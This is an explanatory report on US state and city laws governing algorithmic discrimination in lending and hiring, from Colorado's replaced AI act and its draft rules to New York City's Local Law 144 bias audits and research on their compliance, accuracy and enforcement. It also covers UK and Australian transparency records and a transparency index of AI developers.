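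An applicant who was refused credit could ask a court to reject the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. But the act protects lenders that follow a bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. So she might win on the law and still get nothing for a refusal made while the rule was in force.

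If she had applied for a mortgage, she would have much more law and evidence to rely on. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015, in the Inclusive Communities case, that it allows disparate impact claims. A claimant has to show that a particular policy caused the gap, because a difference in approval rates alone isn't enough. The reasons given for individual refusals could help, since many notices citing postcode would point to the policy. Federal law also requires most mortgage lenders to record each applicant's race and ethnicity and the outcome of the application. Much of this information is public, so someone outside the lender could calculate the 0.70 ratio.

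For most other consumer loans, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about race or ethnic origin. The ban is meant to stop lenders from using the information, but it also prevents outsiders from obtaining it. A lender may ask in order to test its own compliance, and it can often keep the results privileged if it corrects any violation it finds. The bureau no longer treats disparate impact as a violation, so lenders have less reason to run such tests.

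| | Mortgage | Personal loan |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons for a refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Approval rates by ethnic group | Usually possible to calculate from public data | Usually no records of ethnicity |
| Federal disparate impact claim | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | No, under the CFPB's 2026 rule |

Even in mortgage cases, an applicant is unlikely to get much help from the federal government. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, so it is mostly left to private claimants and the states to bring these cases.

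States can still bring such cases, as Massachusetts did against the student lender Earnest, which agreed to pay $2.5 million in July 2025. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. She also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and that some of its refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons. No court ruled on the allegations. The college default rate is a possible proxy for race, like the lender's postcode. An attorney general can demand a lender's internal records, which a refused borrower can't do without first suing.

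New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that spell out disparate impact liability under state law, including for lending. Whether anyone can act on disparities between groups in personal lending now depends heavily on where the applicant lives.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in important decisions about people, such as those on lending, hiring, housing and health care. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from it. HR Dive reported when the governor signed the law that deployers also had to set up a risk management programme, for which they could use the NIST framework, and assess each system's impact every year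 and within 90 days of any modification.

The original law never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly moved its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the whole law with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The main clauses of the two laws compare as follows.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Care to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
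| Search for bias | Impact assessments and a risk management programme | No requirement |
| Discovery of discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No requirement |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Account of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, including how the system contributed | Plain description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
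| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The 2026 act dropped the duty on discrimination and also weakened the duty to explain, although the table shows the second duty as kept. The 2024 act explicitly required the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The 2026 act requires a description of the decision and of the system's role, which a lender could arguably satisfy by writing "we refused your loan, and an automated score influenced the decision". The act leaves the details to rules that the attorney general must adopt.

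The new act is more precise about human review than the old one. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and have enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not default to that output. These conditions would help an applicant whose income the lender had recorded wrongly, but would do little to reduce the gap between groups.

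Deployers must also keep records for three years, but only those needed to show that they complied with the act. The statute's examples are version numbers, change logs and records of mitigation changes. The lender could keep all of these and still have no record linking its decisions to applicants' ethnic origin.

### The case for dropping the duty of care

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to JD Supra's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205*. In his letter, he objected that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent, which is a strange objection because disparate impact law has done the same for decades. The complaint that the law was vague is much stronger. It required reasonable care against discrimination but didn't choose a measure of fairness, and a tool can't satisfy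 all the common measures when base rates differ between groups. The lender could have spent a lot of money to show that its predictions were equally good for both groups and still not known whether the attorney general would accept a ratio of 0.70.

Cost also matters, particularly for a small company that buys one tool and would have had to reassess it every year. The law firm Davis Polk's summary, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules*, lists impact assessments, risk programmes and the duty of care among the old law's most controversial elements. The replacement passed the state Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

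Supporters can also point out that discrimination through an AI system is still illegal where existing law forbids it. The 2026 act makes clear that using an automated system is no defence, and that complying with the act doesn't excuse breaking other laws. It also addresses how far a supplier is liable for its customers' decisions, a question that has taken up much of the Workday case. Colorado courts will divide liability between developer and deployer according to each one's fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended, and neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. A developer that might have to pay damages has some reason to test its model, even if no statute requires it to.

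### The case against

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, criticises Colorado's replacement AI law for removing the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. EPIC also objects that the law exempts many industries and doesn't let people sue companies that violate their rights under it.

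A more basic weakness in the argument from existing liability is that someone has to discover a gap before anyone can be held liable for it. In the lender's case, the only organisation that can easily find it has no duty to look. Existing law may not cover the gap even if someone finds it. The 2026 act preserves any claims Colorado's older statutes allow, but doesn't establish a disparate impact claim for personal loans.

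Still, the 2024 act would not have given applicants the results of impact assessments or approval rates by group, and it too left enforcement to the attorney general. Its main advantage was that the lender would have had to consider whether postcode created a risk of discrimination and record its answer, which the attorney general could then have demanded.

Insurance is a partial exception to the change. A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use data or models that unfairly discriminate and requires them to have a process for detecting such discrimination. The 2026 act treats insurers covered by that law as already compliant in their insurance business. Colorado drivers buying insurance may therefore be protected by bias checks that borrowers don't get.

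### The xAI lawsuit

In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 act, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the law would make developers discriminate by race, sex and religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). Gibson's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) summarises the department's reasoning that outputs inevitably include disparities, so companies facing liability would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared. The department also objected to the law's exemption for systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). An executive order of December 2025 had already claimed that the law might force models to produce "false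 results".

The lender's case shows when this worry is justified. If the lender raised the scores of everyone in group B until the approval rates matched, it would treat people differently because of their ethnic origin, and its predictions would become wrong. It could instead switch to the equally accurate model that uses rent payments, which raises the ratio from 0.70 to 0.89 without taking group membership as an input or making anyone's score false. A court might still object that the lender chose that model for its effect on the groups, which is a harder legal question. The 2024 act also covered only unlawful differences, so a lender with a good enough justification for its gap would have had no duty to remove it.

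The legislature replaced the law before the court ruled on xAI's claims. On April 27, at the request of both sides, a magistrate judge paused enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). The order also gave xAI 28 days after any new law to file that request or amend its complaint, according to HR Dive. Gibson listed the case as ongoing on June 1. EPIC thinks the replacement may have made some or all of the claims moot, which seems likely for those aimed at the duty of care. In July, a federal proposal on state AI laws still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026), although the state had already repealed it.

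### The draft rules on explanations

The attorney general's first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared on August 11. It would restore the requirement that deployers state the principal reasons for a decision, and would require those reasons to be specific and accurate. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but a reference to internal standards would not. If a decision rested on an inference, the deployer would have to identify the inference and the data behind it.

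Colorado's proposed rules would require a deployer to be able to explain accurately why its system contributed to an adverse decision. This is close to the position that the CFPB withdrew in 2025. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a law firm's guide for employers, concludes that a hiring tool becomes unusable in Colorado if its vendor can't supply the principal reasons for an individual output. On a strict reading, a language model that leaves out the role of an applicant's religion would also fail this test, but the omission would be hard to notice if the reasons it gave were plausible.

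The stricter standard would mostly not apply to the imaginary lender. Under the August draft, a creditor that sends the federal notice of refusal has to add only information about the system, its data and the applicant's rights. Regulation B would still govern the lender's reasons for refusing a loan.

One of the draft's sample disclosures explains a decision without addressing whether it was discriminatory. In the sample letter, a bank tells a customer that it sent their debt to collections because of inferences about repayment based on "your geographic location, credit score, and payment history". Location may be a proxy for ethnic origin, as in the lender's town. The letter still counts as a good explanation, though the draft states that its examples don't imply that using such information is lawful. Deployers may also choose to tell people what percentage of consumers received each common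 output, but the draft doesn't suggest breaking the percentages down by group.

A revised draft followed on October 6. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby. They concern several provisions:

- A deployer would have to name every source of personal data, including the sources its suppliers used. The Chamber considers this unworkable and wants to disclose only categories.
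- People could demand their actual score or ranking. The Chamber fears that competitors or fraudsters could use scores to reconstruct a model.
- If a reviewer saw the system's output and the decision was consistent with it, the rules would presume that the output influenced the decision. The deployer could rebut this with evidence such as an independent review of the facts.

The Chamber argues that this presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it would apply even when a reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the system. That is true, but the alternative is to rely on reviewers' accounts of their own thinking. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, some people followed the AI's recommendations even when they considered them poor or unimportant, so a presumption that companies can rebut seems reasonable.

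EPIC and two other groups think the rules are too weak. According to EPIC, its lawyer said at the October 26 public hearing that many of the draft provisions would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

The attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027, the day the act takes effect. The act doesn't make its start conditional on finishing the rules in time, although Davis Polk describes it that way. Businesses asked for at least another year but instead got a statement that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw notes isn't binding. Until 2030, the attorney general will have to give most companies 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing.

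Colorado isn't planning much enforcement. Its General Assembly appropriated $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming the attorney general's department would need 0.4 of an extra employee.

### Illinois and California

Illinois took the opposite approach to Colorado in regulating employers. Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics and requires them to give notice that they use AI for these decisions. People can file a complaint with the state and then sue.

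If the lender were an Illinois employer that screened job applicants by postcode, group B would have a far better claim than under Colorado's new act. But the employer only has to notify people that it uses AI. It doesn't have to give them reasons or selection rates, so an applicant may know that she has a right without having any evidence that the employer violated it. New York City requires a bias audit of some hiring tools, but the Illinois law doesn't require employers to test theirs, so their incentive to test comes from the risk of losing a lawsuit.

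One of California's two sets of rules, employment regulations in force since October 2025, applies the state's discrimination law to automated systems. When someone sues, it is relevant whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. The regulations don't require testing, but an employer that never tested will have a weaker defence. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years, so the records should still exist when a claimant asks for them.

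The other set comes from California's privacy law and, like Colorado's act, applies from January 1, 2027. It gives people notice before a company uses an automated system, a right to learn how the system processed their data, and either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that California's rules cover far fewer systems than Colorado's act. They apply only if a company makes the decision without human involvement, while Colorado's act also applies if the system materially influenced the decision. California also generally exempts smaller companies.

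The lender could therefore avoid California's rules by having a loan officer who understands the score, reviews the application and has the power to change the result. It may not need the loan officer's review, because California's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, which probably includes the data in most consumer loan applications.

For hiring and admissions, the privacy rules do connect the two risks. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a company doesn't have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal if it uses the system solely to assess a candidate's ability to perform, and the system works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. An employer that has never compared results by group would have trouble showing that it qualifies for this exemption. Applicants would lose a human review that often changes little. They would get a test that could reveal a gap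 between groups if regulators require that evidence, but not if regulators accept the employer's word.

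## What happened after disclosure and audit rules took effect

Since July 2023, some employers in New York City have had to publish their hiring tools' results by group, which neither Illinois nor Colorado requires. Colorado's notices and the EU's newest rights to an explanation are too recent to have a comparable record.

Disclosure and audit rules can have four results that are easy to confuse: employers publish reports; the figures in those reports are accurate; job seekers, regulators or lawyers use them; and employers or their suppliers change a tool so that it discriminates less. For example, an employer could publish an accurate report that nobody reads and keep using the same tool.

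### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or sort people for a job or promotion, but only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) interprets this narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore covers an employer that bases 50% of its decision on a tool's score, 30% on a skills test and 20% on an interview, but apparently not one that gives the score and the test 40% each.

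A covered employer needs an independent audit of the tool every year and has to post a summary on its website. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose a tool screens 400 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
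|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

The ratio is 0.84 for both women and Black applicants, above the four-fifths benchmark. The 0.70 ratio for Black women appears only in the combined categories. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, though other discrimination laws still apply. Local Law 144 also doesn't require ratios for age or disability, which are at issue in the Workday case.

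For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, the interview ratio is 0.25. Filippi and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that the median measure can't reliably detect bias and show that it can fail on real recruitment data.

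Employers must notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The hospital group NYU Langone objected that the wait would prolong staff shortages. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, according to its comment on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page. The final rule lets employers put the notice on the jobs section of their website, which should avoid a new wait for every vacancy but also makes the notice easy to miss.

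### How many employers published

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the searches and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

An employer that posted no audit report didn't necessarily break the law. It might not use a covered tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have hidden a bad result. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 267 employers, 14 posted audits, so the compliance rate would be 100% if only those 14 used covered tools, but 7% if 200 did. Of 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

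Some employers probably did withhold bad results. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. Assuming one violation a day, the researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a published ratio of 0.70 could become evidence in a much more expensive lawsuit. They suggest that the law should cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it.

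A later search found more reports. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 44 reports published by early November 2024, which contained 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

### Whether the published figures are accurate

Some audits contain almost no information about real applicants. Auditors are allowed to use test data if there are too few real results, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In one case, the auditor generated fake scores with a random number function. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

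Missing information is a more common problem. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would fall to 30% (45 of 150) and the ratio to 0.60. If it advanced them, the ratio would be 1.27. Under the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belong to one group, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check might be below 0.80. The share falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the others, which seems more realistic.

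Auditors may also pool results from several employers and jobs. If a tool advances 50 of 100 Black applicants and 30 of 100 White applicants for a warehouse job, and the reverse for a finance job, the pooled ratio is 1.00 even though the ratio for each job is 0.60. Dunham (2026) reports a similar effect in practice in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Stanford researchers examined 4 million applications, all screened by one supplier, and found that 26% of Black applicants had applied for at least one position where the tool failed the four-fifths rule for their group, a problem that averages across positions had hidden.

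Auditors can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still report its numbers. There is a statistical reason for this. In the city's own worked example, the only ratio below 0.80 is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom 7 out of 17 advanced. One more success would have raised it to about 0.90. But the exemption mostly removes Indigenous groups, and it may do so every year. (The city's example also contains an error. It has 204 Hispanic applicants advancing in one table and only 172 in another, and the 13 extra applicants in the first table can't account for the difference.)

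Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from what they counted. Wright and colleagues counted ratios and found nine of 386 below 0.80, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found at least one such ratio in 53% of them. An audit with every category in the city's example has 23 ratios. If nine in 386 ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about 42% of audits that size would contain at least one. A single low ratio in an audit is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, especially when the group is small.

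### Whether anyone uses the reports

The law relies partly on job seekers to read the audits and avoid biased tools. The students, who had training and up to 30 minutes per employer, often found nothing. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to guide an applicant. Even a clear report would cover only the tool, so an applicant considering human review instead would have no figures on the reviewers' bias.

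Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has depended mainly on complaints, and the city has received very few. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors phoned the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

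The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. All 32 came from lists of employers that had published audits, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain. The review therefore couldn't have caught an employer that had published nothing. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits.)

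The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint, citing limited resources, and wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the department may investigate proactively but rarely does. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives it no power to do so.

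Enforcement may become stricter. The department has a larger budget and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. As of that November alert, no fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public.

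DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers conduct a privileged review of their audits. This review could improve the audits, but it could also keep their mistakes confidential, as Workday's test results are.

### Public registers of government algorithms

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government bodies to describe the algorithmic tools they use. Each record has a plain-language summary and a more detailed section for experts, according to the Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* page.

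By about April 2026, the government had published 125 records, according to the OECD's account of the standard. It had also met a target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record of every covered tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The target excluded the public bodies attached to departments and any tool a department had failed to identify. The total number of tools is therefore unknown, much as in New York. State auditors raised a similar concern in August 2026 about New York City's own use of AI, because the city relies on its agencies to report their tools, according to City & State New York (2026).

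Nobody seems to have published a count of how many British records mention bias testing, though the records are in a searchable repository, so someone could make one. According to Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published*, the records cover training data, the technology, how departments manage risks, and the role of trained staff. A record could include all of this without any results by group. The experiments with professionals suggest that a statement about trained staff offers little reassurance about bias.

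Mandatory disclosures aren't always useful. In February 2025, Australia began requiring government bodies to publish AI transparency statements. A year later, many were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

### What AI developers tell deployers

An employer or lender that uses a general-purpose language model depends on its developer for information about training data and testing. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other institutions, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build a model, the model itself and its use. For the latest edition (December 2025), seven companies submitted reports about their main models and the researchers prepared reports for six other companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment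 of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that companies' average score on a transparency index was 40, significantly lower than in the previous edition. The average had risen by 21 points between the first two editions, so companies can evidently disclose more when they choose to. Part of the fall may be due to changes in which companies and questions the index covers.

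Stanford HAI's article of the same title reports that xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each and disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or any steps to reduce those risks. All 13 companies shared little or nothing about their models' effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have no incentive to be highly transparent.

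A deployer can get more information by choosing its supplier carefully. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine on questions about how they build their models. The score measures general disclosure, not bias, so a lender would still need to test the model on its own applicants.

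### Whether discrimination fell

Researchers have measured publication much more thoroughly than anything that is supposed to follow from it.

| | New York hiring audits | UK government records | Index of AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Reports counted; number of covered employers unknown | Records counted; number of tools unknown | Scored for 13 companies |
| Accuracy | Partly checked; serious gaps found | No known study | Not what the index scores |
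| Use by someone | Searches and complaint lines tested; effect on job seekers' choices unknown | No known study | No known study |
| Less discrimination | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The closest evidence of change in New York comes from comparing audits over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 cases with reports for both 2023 and 2024. Some of the later reports seemed to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones. Others used newer data without indicating whether the supplier had changed the tool, so a better ratio might reflect a fairer tool or just different applicants. Some employers also replaced the old report at the same web address, which removed the evidence needed for a comparison. After Gender Shades, by contrast, researchers could measure improvement because they ran the same test twice.

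One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City. The effect on discrimination depends on how fairly the employer's staff choose without the tools, and the city's law doesn't require anyone to measure that. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime. Wright and colleagues are a little more positive, and think the law's best chance of doing good is to make employers pause, record their results and discuss whether they need the tools at all.

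The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. Applicants whom a tool rejected never became employees, so the study may miss the people Local Law 144 was meant to protect.
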